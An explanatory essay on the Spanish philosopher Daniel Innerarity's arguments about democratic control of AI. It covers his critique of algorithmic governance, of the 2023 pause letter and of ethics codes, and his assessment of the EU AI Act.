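# Daniel Innerarity on the democratic governance and regulation of AI

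## Who is Daniel Innerarity, and why does he want democracies to control AI?

Daniel Innerarity (born 1959) is a Spanish political philosopher who studies how democracies govern complex societies and, in recent years, what happens to them when they hand decisions to artificial intelligence. He is a research professor at the University of the Basque Country and heads Globernance, the Institute for Democratic Governance, according to *Daniel Innerarity*, his profile at the Basque science foundation Ikerbasque. He is also a part-time professor at the European University Institute (EUI) in Florence, where he has held the Chair in AI and Democracy. The EUI dates the chair's programme, funded by the Spanish government and the European Union, to 2021–2025, but he seems to have kept the chair after that. The EUI's *Daniel Innerarity* page lists him as chair, and the poster for the University of Macerata's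 *AI and Democracy* (2026), a seminar held in February 2026, gives him the same title.

Innerarity is also a regular columnist for El País, La Vanguardia and El Correo/Diario Vasco, according to the *Biografía de Daniel Innerarity* on his own site, danielinnerarity.es. On 3 December 2026 he received the Gold Medal of Navarre. The Basque public broadcaster, EITB, in *Daniel Innerarityk Nafarroako Urrezko Domina jaso du, demokraziari egindako ekarpenagatik* (2026), credited him with creating the world's first chair in AI and democracy.

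His main work on the subject is a book of 14 chapters, Innerarity (2025), *Una teoría crítica de la inteligencia artificial* ("A critical theory of artificial intelligence"), which won the Eugenio Trías essay prize. He wrote most of it while holding the Florence chair and finished it at the Institut für Sozialforschung in Frankfurt, the home of the Frankfurt School. The title refers to that school's tradition of critical theory, in which theorists ask which social structures make a practice seem inevitable and how it could be different.

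### Automation and self-government

Innerarity writes that for much of the twentieth century, the main political question was how much to leave to the state and how much to the market. He thinks the main question now is whether and how far algorithmic procedures should govern people's lives, and how to combine the benefits of automation with self-government.

Innerarity sees this as partly an old problem. States counted, classified and standardised long before they had computers, and he cites the historian Jon Agar, who traces the computer's roots to public administration. Bureaucracy, too, was meant to replace individual whim with impersonal procedure. AI differs, on his account, because people start giving up the decision itself rather than just using an instrument. Systems that learn make matters worse, because the function that processes the data changes during training. A democracy needs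 a chain of responsibility from each public decision back to the people, and such systems make it hard to say who decided.

Innerarity gave an example in *Common sense is the great difference between human and artificial intelligence*, an interview with the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya. He said an algorithm in the Dutch benefits system flagged migrants' mistake as fraud, when a human would have understood at once that they had a poor command of Dutch.

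Innerarity rejects two common views of technology that would make his question pointless. The first is that technology is neutral, so that everything depends on how people use it. He objects that this ignores how a technology's structure conditions what people can do with it. Somebody has chosen what a system counts and maximises, and the user inherits those choices. He applies the point to government in *Defensa y crítica de la gobernanza algorítmica* (Innerarity, 2024), an article in the journal of the Barcelona think tank CIDOB, where he calls for people to identify the value judgements inside any procedure presented as beyond dispute.

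The other view is determinism, which holds that technology runs its own course and society adapts. Innerarity thinks even the words "impact" and "disruption" imply this, because they suggest that digitalisation comes from outside society. He would rather see it as reflecting changes in society's own structure. He takes from Max Horkheimer, who led the Frankfurt institute in the 1930s, the motto that things need not be this way. If technology is neither neutral nor fated, people can argue about its design and change it. Doing so is politicisation, which means opening to public dispute and decision a matter that experts treated as technical or settled. This is also why he chooses political critique over the two other responses to AI that he weighs, a pause and ethics codes.

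He isn't entirely consistent here. When his UOC interviewer asked whether he was anticipating events that hadn't happened, he answered, "It's coming. It's unstoppable." He was talking about algorithmic governance, the use of automated systems to make or prepare public authorities' decisions. A charitable reading is that he thinks these systems will spread regardless, but that people can still choose how they are designed. He doesn't explain why the spread is inevitable, though, and a strict opponent of determinism would want to know.

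### The 2023 argument

Innerarity (2023) makes his most compact case for keeping politics in human hands in a short journal paper, *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy*. He finds that both those who are hopeful about AI and those who fear it assume that it could one day run politics, and that only better data or more computing power is missing. He replies that AI is unable to do certain things well, whatever anyone thinks it ought to do. He calls this limit "less normative than epistemological".

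Innerarity begins with how algorithms decide. They do well, he writes, with "if… then" decision trees, where the relation between input and output is clear. They sort the world into categories of 0 and 1, and give binary responses even when they work with likelihoods. To do this, they strip a case of its context. They also need someone to define the problem first. He puts this most clearly in the CIDOB article, where he argues that algorithms pursue goals that people set in advance and are of little help in choosing those goals.

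Most political questions, he continues, are different. Their aims are ambiguous or disputed, and people often disagree about what the problem is. Politics also has to deal with situations that nobody foresaw, in which it is hard to tell which facts are relevant. Innerarity calls this difficulty the "frame problem", using the term in the broader sense that philosophers later gave it. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who described the problem in 1969, were asking how a formal system could represent what an action changes without listing everything it leaves unchanged.

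The next idea is contingency, meaning that things could always be different. Innerarity places politics where the right course is still unclear after everyone has gathered the data, heard the experts and run the calculations. Somebody has to decide anyway, and the decision can still be refuted and changed. He sees democratic habits such as tolerating criticism and letting the opposition take power primarily as ways to guard against error under these conditions.

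Innerarity's claim of impossibility is narrower than the paper's title suggests. He grants that a society could hand its politics to AI, but denies that it could do so because the AI was better at politics, and he predicts "a series of bad decisions about the central issues of politics". This thesis compares two ways of deciding, so it needs evidence, but the paper has no case in which a machine and an elected body worked on the same question.

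Innerarity also argues that a democracy's right to decide ultimately comes from the people's authorisation, even though he thinks democracies usually decide better than the alternatives. In the CIDOB article he calls this argument "decisional" as opposed to epistemic, and says that citizens hold the power to decide, however well or badly they use it. An algorithm may hold a great deal of information about what individuals prefer and still lack any collective mandate.

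### Dividing a city budget

Innerarity illustrates the division of labour with New York's system for assigning pupils to schools, an example he takes from Julia Krüger and Konrad Lischka. The system can either satisfy as many individual preferences as possible or aim for a balanced social mix in each school. There are good reasons for both goals, and the city must still debate which to favour or how far to compromise, whatever algorithm it uses.

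A budget shows the same thing with numbers (the example is an illustration and not his). Suppose a city council has €10 million to split between buses and home care for elderly residents. Suppose also that good data show the benefit of each service rising with the square root of the money spent on it, so that every extra million helps a bit less than the one before. Software then looks for the bus budget x, in millions of euros, that makes this sum as large as possible:

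w√x + (1 − w)√(10 − x)

Here w is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the city puts on buses. The ratio of bus money to care money is exactly (w/(1 − w))². With equal weights, each service gets €5 million. If buses count for twice as much as care, they get €8 million and care gets €2 million.

Software can do nearly all of this work. It can estimate the curves, forecast how many people will need care in five years, find the best split and check afterwards whether the forecasts held. Following a taxonomy by Gianluca Misuraca and Colin van Noordt, Innerarity counts resource allocation and the prediction of scenarios among the government tasks where AI is very useful. But no amount of data about buses or care can determine w. A commuter and a pensioner can agree on every forecast and still disagree about what w should be. The formula also takes the €10 million as fixed, and a resident might reasonably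 say that the council should raise a tax instead.

Software could try to infer w from how residents behave. Innerarity calls government on this model a "democracy of recommendations", after the systems that suggest purchases on Amazon. He objects that it replaces the explicit will of the citizen with the implicit will of the consumer. In his view, what people want in politics depends on what they say they want. Someone who drives everywhere may still think the city should pay for buses, and no one could learn that from the car's location data.

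### Where the epistemic claim gives way

Innerarity's description of how AI works is the weakest part of the 2023 paper. "If… then" trees fairly describe older rule-based software, but not large language models. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well, and nobody writes the resulting rules. The model uses the surrounding text at every step, so it can usually work out whether "the service" in a complaint means the bus or the care worker. Its raw output is a set of probabilities. The hardware stores everything as zeros and ones, but it can store a forecast of 63% that way too, and the program doesn't have to round it to a yes.

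Innerarity makes part of this correction himself in his book's introduction, where he notes that learning systems work adaptively and don't follow preprogrammed rules. Yet the last chapter has almost the same section headings as the 2023 paper, and Urteaga (2026), in *Reseña de Innerarity, D. (2025). Una teoría crítica de la inteligencia artificial*, summarises its thesis in the old terms, as the claim that there are things AI cannot do because it isn't capable of them. In the interview, Innerarity also says that machines lack common sense and that "everything has to be spelled out for them", which is hard to reconcile with the fact that millions of people instruct AI systems in loose, everyday language.

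Forecasting is a harder test because it requires judgement from incomplete information, which Innerarity counts among the special human gifts. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). The best humans haven't fallen behind in general. On a separate set of questions from May to August 2026, ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots finished in a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026). But even a tie conflicts with the paper's claim. Innerarity attributes the limit to the technology itself, "whatever its evolutionary state", so he cannot defend the claim by pointing to the poor quality of the systems available in 2023.

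He can say that, unlike in politics, every question in a forecasting contest has an answer that arrives on a known date, so the organisers can score each forecast. Nobody can score the weight given to buses this way. So the part of his argument about uncertainty looks badly damaged, but the part about disputed goals holds up much better.

It holds up, but with a consequence that Innerarity doesn't draw. If there is no fact about the right w, then human beings know it no better than machines do, and a professor of transport economics can't find it in the data either. The reason for leaving the choice to the residents would then be their standing to decide, since it is their city and their money. Once the epistemic claim is limited to what the evidence supports, it is very close to the legitimacy claim.

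### Does the legitimacy claim stand alone?

Innerarity's case for democracy mostly holds without his claim about the limits of knowledge, but he ties the two together more tightly than he needs to. In the 2023 paper he writes that "Democracy exists because of not knowing", and that the definitive justification for giving laypeople the last word over experts is that decisions are unavoidable. By that reasoning, a machine that steadily reduced what we don't know would also weaken the case for democracy. He makes a stronger argument a few lines earlier, that even if algorithms could take over the entire process of decision, a democracy couldn't establish that their decisions were correct without appealing to the free political will of its people.

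If an AI system produced city budgets that residents, looking back after five years, preferred to the council's, that would be a strong reason to consult it. But it wouldn't show that the system, or the company behind it, had a right to spend the money, just as a neighbour's talent for saving doesn't give them a right to someone else's bank account.

The legitimacy claim can't make people care about legitimacy. In the interview, Innerarity distinguishes legitimacy based on procedures from legitimacy based on results, and describes tremendous pressure to make results the only criterion. He has met well-educated democrats who are starting to find the Chinese model "not so bad after all". He wants academics to make a better case for procedures and the political system to deliver more. If AI's advice keeps improving, democracies will lose more by ignoring it, and voters will notice.

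Voters might even choose to let the machine decide. Innerarity's wording in the CIDOB article seems at first to allow this. He writes that algorithmic governance can be democratic only when the people have expressly authorised its goals and procedures in a political act. A referendum would be such an act. But he also writes that everything in a democracy must stay open to repoliticisation, which rules out a permanent handover. Voters who gave up the power to withdraw their mandate could not reconsider it. This fits his description of democracy as "a regime of second chances" when he accepted the medal in Navarre, as reported by Europa Press in *Daniel Innerarity recoge la Medalla de Oro destacando que la democracia es…* (2026).

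### Delegating without letting go

In the book, Innerarity says he is looking for something beyond both the illusion of control and the renunciation of control, a formula he credits to the sociologist of science Helga Nowotny. The illusion is that people could follow and approve everything an automated system does. Trying to do so would ruin the performance that made the system worth having. Renunciation means letting the system run and hoping for the best.

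He illustrates the illusion with the British "Red Flag Act" of 1865, which limited road vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required a person to walk ahead carrying a red flag. People kept control because the machine moved at their pace. Later they kept control through safer cars and better rules. The comparison is perhaps too encouraging. Car crashes are visible and local, and lawmakers had decades to learn from them, but a skewed benefits algorithm can process thousands of files before anyone sees a pattern.

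In the book's ninth chapter, as Urteaga describes it, Innerarity examines the growing tendency to delegate decisions to machines and the wish to control what has been delegated, then asks under what conditions delegation might itself count as control. Governments already do something similar. A minister who sets a clear task for a competent office, and can change the task or take it back, often has more control than one who insists on signing every letter. In the budget example, the council would let the software compute the split but keep the power to change w, add a third service or stop using the program. Democratic control in this sense is the power of citizens and their institutions to set, question and change the purposes that AI serves, without supervising each operation.

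Innerarity gives some reasons why keeping a power is easier than being able to use it. In the CIDOB article, he cites the legal scholar Danielle Citron and warns that people too readily accept automated output as accurate. An automated result looks neutral, so officials feel less need to justify it. A council might confirm the same w every year simply because the recommended split looks like a finding. He adds that if citizens can't supervise or control algorithmic decisions in any way, the result doesn't deserve to be called self-government.

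In the UOC interview, Innerarity asks for explicit, even political, human intervention across an AI system's entire life cycle. He is a little more exact in his abstract for a 2026 talk, "People in AI", in the conference book of SIPEIA (2026), the Italian society for AI ethics. There he writes that people should be present at different moments and in different ways, "according to what is at stake". This is sensible and avoids the person with the red flag, but it doesn't settle who ranks the stakes, or what happens when a system that seemed to be doing routine work turns out to have been making policy. For those cases he has to rely on institutions such as parliaments and independent audits.

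## Why does he reject a pause and find ethics codes insufficient?

In the introduction to his book, Innerarity names three possible responses to the growing habit of delegating decisions to AI: a moratorium, codes of ethics, and political critique. He chooses political critique because he thinks a moratorium restrains the technology too much and ethics too little. He rejects the moratorium outright but keeps ethics as a supplement to politics.

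### What the open letter asked for

Innerarity is referring to the moratorium requested in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. In the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It argued that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" could pose profound risks and that developers should plan for it with matching care, but were instead in "an out-of-control race" to build ever more powerful digital minds (quoted in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, 2023, from Mila, the Quebec institute Bengio founded).

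The proposed pause was to be public and verifiable, and to include every important developer. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. If the companies refused, governments were to impose a moratorium.

Innerarity replied in April with *Moratoire artificiel* (2023), an essay for the French journal Esprit, and reused most of it in the book. He thought the letter's reasons were good but its procedures were confused. He accepts that discrimination, loss of control, insecure work and disinformation are real dangers, and that law is falling further behind technology. He also grants that a pause would let lawmakers act ahead of the research instead of reacting to it, but he writes in the book that "things don't work that way."

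### Who would gain, and who would obey?

Innerarity suspects that the call for a pause came from an alliance of losers, in which firms that had fallen behind wanted to slow the race. The suspicion has some support, since Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, who both ran AI companies, were among the early signatories listed by Fortune (2023). But Bengio, who had no rival chatbot to sell, also signed.

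He also suspects the opposite, that a pause would favour the firms that already had large language models. This fits the letter poorly, because its terms would have stopped OpenAI from training anything beyond GPT-4 while letting everybody else work up to that level. OpenAI would have kept its product but lost some of its lead. Even if a pause did benefit some firms, it could still be a sensible safety rule.

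His point about enforcement is much stronger. He finds a binding global rule "unimaginable" while states compete over technology, and he sees no reason why dominant companies would give up their position voluntarily. No pause happened, and six months after the letter Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, told The Guardian (2023) that he hadn't expected it to stop the companies, whose executives were caught in a "race to the bottom".

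However, Tegmark's explanation is also the letter's main premise. If no company can risk slowing down alone, the remedy has to be a rule that binds them all, and the failure of a voluntary appeal doesn't prove that governments could never agree on one. Innerarity also relies on agreement being possible, since he urges states in his UNESCO report, *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* (2024), to keep pursuing universal standards despite their rivalry. Rival states would give up less by adopting standards than by pausing development, but standards, like a pause, would need someone to enforce them.

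He also worries that laboratories would keep training in secret, and that "largely open and transparent" work would become opaque. But the models in question were already no longer open. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware and training data from its technical report. Training on that scale would also be hard to hide, because it takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Still, the letter contained no method for verifying a pause, and in 2023 no inspectorate was ready to do this.

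### What exactly would stop?

Innerarity asks whether a pause would apply to research or to its applications, and in which fields. He thinks it would be a grave mistake to interrupt work on medicine, energy saving or climate change, and notes that much basic research serves several fields at once.

The institute had answered this by 31 March in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), explaining that it wanted to pause only the training of models larger than GPT-4. Other research and the use of systems already on the market could continue. A hospital, for example, could have kept developing a program that reads X-rays. Part of the objection still holds, because doctors and chemists also use general models, and delaying those models might delay a treatment. But the book repeats the question two years later without addressing the institute's answer.

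In his main argument against a pause, Innerarity asks whether we are so sure that leaving the models as they are is less dangerous than improving them. The question is fair, but he doesn't answer it. A supporter of the pause would say that pausing by mistake only delays the benefits by six months, while some harms are permanent.

He uses nearly the same reasoning in the UNESCO report, where he asks for ex ante oversight (checks before a system is put to use) because it is often difficult or impossible to "undo the damage" afterwards. A system that fails such a check is in effect paused. So he may object more to stopping everybody until a fixed date than to stopping as such, although he doesn't put it this way.

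He also finds the letter inconsistent, because six months could hardly be enough to neutralise a threat as grave as the one it describes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, saw a similar mismatch but drew the opposite conclusion. He wrote in TIME that six months would be better than nothing, but that he hadn't signed because the letter was "asking for too little". The institute could reply that it had asked for *at least* six months, and wanted the time to write safety rules, which is a smaller task than removing the threat.

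A later letter from the institute avoids the problem. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, more than 50,000 signatories endorsed a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task. Instead of having a fixed term, the ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that the work could be done safely and strong public support for it. Innerarity might welcome the requirement for public support because it is democratic, but his doubts about enforcement would apply equally to this ban.

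### The red flag and the ship

Innerarity opens the Esprit essay with the Red Flag Act, which limited vehicles to walking pace, and uses it to argue against the pause. He later used the same law in the book to illustrate the illusion of control, and there he corrected the speeds he had got wrong in the essay.

The comparison doesn't quite support his case. Parliament wrote the Act for steam-driven road engines, two decades before the petrol car, and light vehicles escaped its speed limits only in 1896. The Act was a lasting restriction on use, whereas the letter proposed a temporary stop to training and left existing systems in use. The Act is also an example of regulation, the instrument Innerarity prefers. It's a good warning that lawmakers can misjudge a technology they barely know, but that applies to parliaments regulating AI at least as much as to people who want to pause it.

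His other image comes from Otto Neurath, the Austrian philosopher who compared human knowledge to a ship that sailors must repair on the open sea because they can't reach a port. Neurath was arguing against Descartes, who wanted to discard existing knowledge and start again from secure foundations. Innerarity applies the image to AI because so many people and institutions develop it that he thinks it unrealistic to expect its evolution to follow a plan. He wants critics to work alongside the developers and in dialogue with them. This is persuasive against anyone who hopes to settle all the rules before allowing the technology. But it doesn't rule out slowing down, and in 2023 the institute was asking developers not to start on more powerful systems.

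Innerarity's example from real politics is the EU's AI Act. He says it took years to adopt and then two more to apply, which he reads as a sign of how complex the matter is. A supporter of the pause could use the same dates to argue that legislators need more time than the laboratories give them.

His rejection of a pause seems to fit poorly with his other views. In an interview with Silverio (2025) for the magazine Ethic, he called technological accelerationism a threat to the democratic tradition that people must fight, and said the old debate between left and right had become one between haste and deliberation. Someone who sides with deliberation needs a way to get time for it. His reply that "things don't work that way" also seems inconsistent with his motto that things need not be this way.

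Others also oppose a pause. ELLIS Alicante's *A questionable pause in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), first published in El País, ends with a call to regulate AI intelligently and to act against companies' abusive practices. In Fontevecchia's September 2026 interview *No debemos intentar frenar la IA*, the Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi, who directs Yale's Digital Ethics Center, was still arguing against attempts to slow AI.

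### Did the letter exaggerate?

In the Esprit essay, Innerarity calls the letter alarmist. He writes that the idea of a moratorium suggests "completely exaggerated capabilities" and that ChatGPT is less extraordinary than it looks. He adds that machines had beaten people at chess and Go without catastrophe. In the book he drops the word "alarmism" but keeps the charge of exaggeration, and he still says the victory of artificial over human intelligence belongs to a "fictitious world".

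The charge had some force in the spring of 2023, when GPT-4 made many elementary mistakes, but it has very little now. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of what was then the most famous open problem in mathematics, in October 2026, and that human experts have since unpacked the argument. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the full Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

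According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search, starting in a simpler mathematical setting, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Nobody has a human-readable version. Alpöge's attempt at one passed 250,000 pages, and Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

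AI also writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, including code for building its successors. This matters more for the letter's argument than the mathematics does, because the institute was worried about a race, and AI now helps the laboratories move faster.

Innerarity could point out that a human steered the proof, and that mathematics, like forecasting, has right answers. He could also draw on Floridi's view that AI has agency without intelligence, producing effects without understanding anything. All of this may be right, but the argument for a pause requires only that highly capable machines are being built faster than anyone can make them safe, whether or not they understand anything. The letter's critics underestimated how soon such machines would arrive.

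The unreadable proof does support another of his concerns. Mathematicians can trust a result they can't follow because a program checks each line. No such program checks a decision to end a family's housing benefit, so if officials can't explain it, nobody can show that it was right.

Innerarity also argues that talk of extreme risks distracts people from the problems AI causes now, and that AI needn't surpass us to cause them. He is plainly right that AI can cause problems without surpassing us, but evidence of the distraction is harder to find. In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the institute noted that in the six months after the letter, the EU had strengthened its draft AI law and the US Congress had held hearings. The institute has an interest in claiming influence, and the EU had begun its law long before the letter. Even so, lawmakers could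 apparently worry about both kinds of risk.

The record is also consistent with Innerarity's view that the letter was a rhetorical act whose main value was to alert the public. He agrees with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that it is good that the letter exists.

He seems to have made no direct statement on pauses or extinction risk since the book. He came closest in the UOC interview, where he described a "digital hysteria" of inflated hopes and disproportionate panic, and offered his book as a sedative.

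### Why ethics brakes too little

Codes of ethics are statements of principle for people who build or use AI, usually without legal force. They are meant to steer the technology, not stop it, so most of the objections above don't apply to them. One of Innerarity's other complaints is that they repeat one another, especially when they call emphatically for humane technology. He jokes that the number of such appeals is inversely proportional to the novelty of their proposals.

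Repetition can be useful, because if a hundred institutions independently ask for transparency, lawmakers have a fair idea of what would command support. It becomes a problem when nobody acts on the shared principles. Innerarity cites Brent Mittelstadt, an Oxford researcher in data ethics, who argued in 2019 that principles alone can't guarantee ethical AI. Mittelstadt compared AI development with medicine, which has long-standing professional norms, ways of turning principles into practice, and legal accountability for violations. AI developers had little of this. Without such safeguards, a company can publish a code, carry on as before, and tell the legislature that regulation is unnecessary.

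Innerarity doesn't want to add to what he calls a litany of complaints about "ethics washing". His less familiar objection is that an appeal to good conduct brings back the idea that technology is neutral and only its use matters. So even a sincere code can fail to change anything.

He gives the example of a search engine company that publishes its ranking criteria and discriminates against no one. Its conduct would meet the usual ethical standards, but a single private company would still control how the public accesses digital information.

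For example, a regional newspaper might get half its readers through search (the figures are illustrative, not his). The search company decides to rank short answers above long articles, announces the change and applies it to every site. The newspaper loses a third of those readers, or a sixth of its audience. The company has deceived nobody and favoured nobody, but it has changed what a region reads, and the inhabitants can't vote it out. An ethics auditor would ask whether the ranking was fair, while a parliament could ask why one company does the ranking, and could make it share its index with competitors or pay for a public alternative.

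Innerarity sees a wider confusion behind this, in which people treat politics as a branch of applied ethics. Citizens disagree about more than what is good or bad. Two councillors, for example, can disagree about how to divide a budget without thinking each other immoral. He also complains that those who write the norms often don't understand the technology, while those who understand it treat the norms too lightly. And he thinks people write the codes to protect democracy without first doing the conceptual work of establishing how far automation changes it. A code may require human oversight, for example, without specifying what that means for an official who approves four hundred automated decisions a day.

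A moral philosopher could fairly object that ethics deals with power at length. Philip Pettit, for example, argues that a person at the mercy of another is unfree even if the other is kind. By that standard, the search company's position is objectionable however well the company behaves. Innerarity leaves room for this objection, since he criticizes ethics only "in the sense of codes of conduct". The critique he calls political overlaps a good deal with what Pettit's readers would call ethics.

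### The codes he supports

Innerarity still gives ethics a role in his UNESCO report. He builds it on UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which 193 states adopted in 2021. UNESCO commissioned the report, so a somewhat favourable view of the Recommendation was to be expected. But the Recommendation includes practical measures as well as principles. Innerarity points to its method for assessing a system's ethical impact, its provision for an independent AI ethics officer, and its guidelines on appeals for people harmed by a system. The Recommendation isn't legally binding, but it calls for national and international regulation, so states can hardly use it as an excuse for not legislating.

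He also wants states to promote codes of good practice for companies as a measure against misinformation. The provincial council of Gipuzkoa, in the Basque Country, adopted a code of ethics for data and AI in 2023, which he calls "a good example" in a footnote. The example suits his argument because, unlike a company's managers, the people who run the council can be voted out if it ignores its own code.

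More surprisingly, Innerarity includes company ethics committees among the institutions that could give AI public legitimacy, alongside civil society groups that monitor algorithms and public agencies that supervise them. He evidently values these committees, because in the Esprit essay he criticises Elon Musk for dismantling the ones in his companies. But Musk's decision also shows their weakness, since an owner who can abolish a committee doesn't have to listen to it. The search company's committee might well catch an unfair ranking, but it would be unlikely to recommend that the company give up its dominance of the market, and it couldn't force the company to do so.

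Innerarity writes in the same report that self-regulation has not been enough to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. He wants laws that set up independent oversight and prevent damage, because large companies can usually pay a fine quickly, whatever its size.

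## What does he think of the European approach and the AI Act?

Innerarity thinks well of the European approach. In the introduction to his book, he writes that the European Union is regulating AI more effectively and faster than anyone else. But there and in the UNESCO report, he mostly discusses how the EU made its law and says very little about the law's articles. This fits his claim that philosophers are less interested in how to regulate than in what makes a regulation legitimate.

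### What the law requires

The AI Act sets duties according to risk. It bans a few practices outright, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. Systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a state benefit count as high-risk, as does AI that keeps products such as medical devices safe. Providers of these systems must manage risks, check their data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Chatbots must tell users that they are machines, and most other AI, such as spam filters, carries no special duties. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as large language models, which can perform many different tasks. Their developers must document them, summarise the training data and respect copyright. The law presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and its developer must then also test for serious dangers and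 report serious incidents. The law entered into force on 1 August 2024, the bans applied from February 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. Most high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

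### How fast was Europe?

The Act took just over three years to approve, though Innerarity writes that it took four. The Commission proposed it in April 2021 (Haataja and Bryson, *Reflections on the EU's AI Act*, 2022). The Council adopted it in May 2024, as Samila notes in *La IA en Europa* (2024), a conversation with Gabriele Mazzini, the law's main architect. Innerarity may have been counting from the Commission's February 2020 white paper on AI, which he cites in the UNESCO report.

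He also slightly overstates Europe's speed. China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022 and those on generative AI services in August 2023, a year before the AI Act entered into force. China's rules are narrower, and its regulators don't have to win over an opposition, so he could still say that Europe was faster than other democracies. But Europe has lost some of that lead since he wrote the book. South Korea passed a general AI law after the EU did and has applied it since January 2026, while the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems are still a year away.

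Innerarity excuses the Act's slowness because many parties had to agree on it, including the technology companies it would regulate. Ortega-Esquembre (2023), in *Sobre los diferentes ritmos del derecho y la Inteligencia Artificial*, is less forgiving and calls the mismatch between the pace of law and that of AI a "social pathology". Both can be right, since a delay can have a good explanation and still do harm.

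The number of parties doesn't fully explain the pace, though. In November 2023, with the negotiations nearly over, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models should largely regulate themselves, which European companies building such models had lobbied for. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have applied. The same institutions had needed three years to agree on the duties but only eight months to postpone them. Moving a date is easier than writing a law, but the pace also seems to depend partly on who wants the result.

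### Expecting surprise

Innerarity takes his main lesson from generative AI, which produces text, images or code. He points out in the UNESCO report that the early drafts of the AI Act overlooked it and that it became a key topic near the end.

The 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted systems by their intended purpose, so software for ranking job applicants was high-risk. A language model can both rank applicants and write poems, and its developer may not know about either use. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, lawmakers had to agree on duties for the model itself, regardless of how people used it.

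Innerarity concludes that technology is largely unpredictable, but that lawmakers should still act, stay vigilant and be ready to learn. Few people would disagree. It would be more useful to know which kinds of rule cope well with surprise, and an episode he mentions in the book gives some indication. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority blocked it under a 2016 EU data protection law. The law doesn't mention chatbots, but it gives people rights over their data whatever the technology, and Italy already had an office with the power to enforce it. OpenAI made changes, and the service returned about a month later.

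He also answers those who would rather wait. He writes that they first argue that early regulation would stifle a technology, and then, once everybody uses it, that its popularity shows consumers have embraced it and makes regulation needless. By this reasoning, the right time to regulate never comes. This is a good point, but it doesn't show that either argument is false, and early rules can certainly go wrong. The argument from popularity is weaker, since a parent who joins a messaging app because the school uses it hasn't approved of how the app works. Innerarity could have said this, as he distinguishes between what people want as consumers and as citizens. Instead he insists that "inaction is not an option", while granting that democracies can manage digital change only to a limited extent.

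In the book he also warns that applying a "legal technology" to a computing technology isn't enough if we don't understand what we are dealing with. He doesn't direct this at the AI Act, but its article on human oversight might illustrate his point. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to trust the output too much. But an official can be aware of this tendency and still approve the output too readily when busy.

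Anna Levitina, a contributor to a 2024 journal issue on algorithmic inequality, argues that EU law deals inadequately with the quality of human oversight. Innerarity, Colomina Saló and Cantero Gamito (2024) summarise this criticism in *Introducción. Desigualdad algorítmica* without endorsing or rejecting it.

### Why he wants checks before fines

Innerarity's clearest demand is for ex ante oversight. He accepts that penalties are important but wouldn't rely on them alone, because large companies can pay them and some damage is permanent.

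A fine can fail to deter a company, as this illustrative example (not Innerarity's) shows. Suppose a company with €20 billion in annual revenue would gain €300 million by ignoring one of its duties for a general-purpose model. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €600 million. If the company thinks regulators have a one-in-three chance of catching it, the expected fine is €200 million, which is less than it would gain by breaking the rule. Even the maximum fine would deter it only if regulators caught at least half of such breaches.

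A bigger fine could fix this, so his argument about irreversible damage is the better one. The Dutch benefits case he mentions is a good example. The tax authority wrongly demanded large repayments from thousands of families, and some lost their homes. They were compensated years later, but couldn't get the lost time back.

But oversight before release is hard to reconcile with his lesson about surprise. Inspectors can test only for harms that somebody has thought of, and the early drafts of the Act overlooked generative AI. He also needs checks that continue after release, and he seems to include them in the UOC interview when he demands human intervention across a system's whole life cycle.

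### The Act by his standards

Innerarity wrote both the book and the UNESCO report before the Omnibus. The assessments below apply his demands to the law as it stood in early December 2026, but they are not his own.

The Act does provide for ex ante oversight, but much of it isn't independent. For most high-risk uses, including benefits, the provider checks its own system, signs a declaration and puts it on the market. Outside bodies check some biometric systems, as well as products that already needed outside approval, such as many medical devices. A public authority must also assess how the system might affect fundamental rights, name the groups it could harm and notify a supervisor, but it doesn't need the supervisor's consent. Under these rules, the Dutch tax authority would have been assessing a system it already believed in, though having to write down who might suffer could still have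 made somebody stop and think. Authorities don't have to make these assessments until December 2027.

Developers of general-purpose models also do their own testing. But since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%…* (August 2026). The power over market access partly answers Innerarity's worry about fines, because a company can't remove a restriction by paying a fine.

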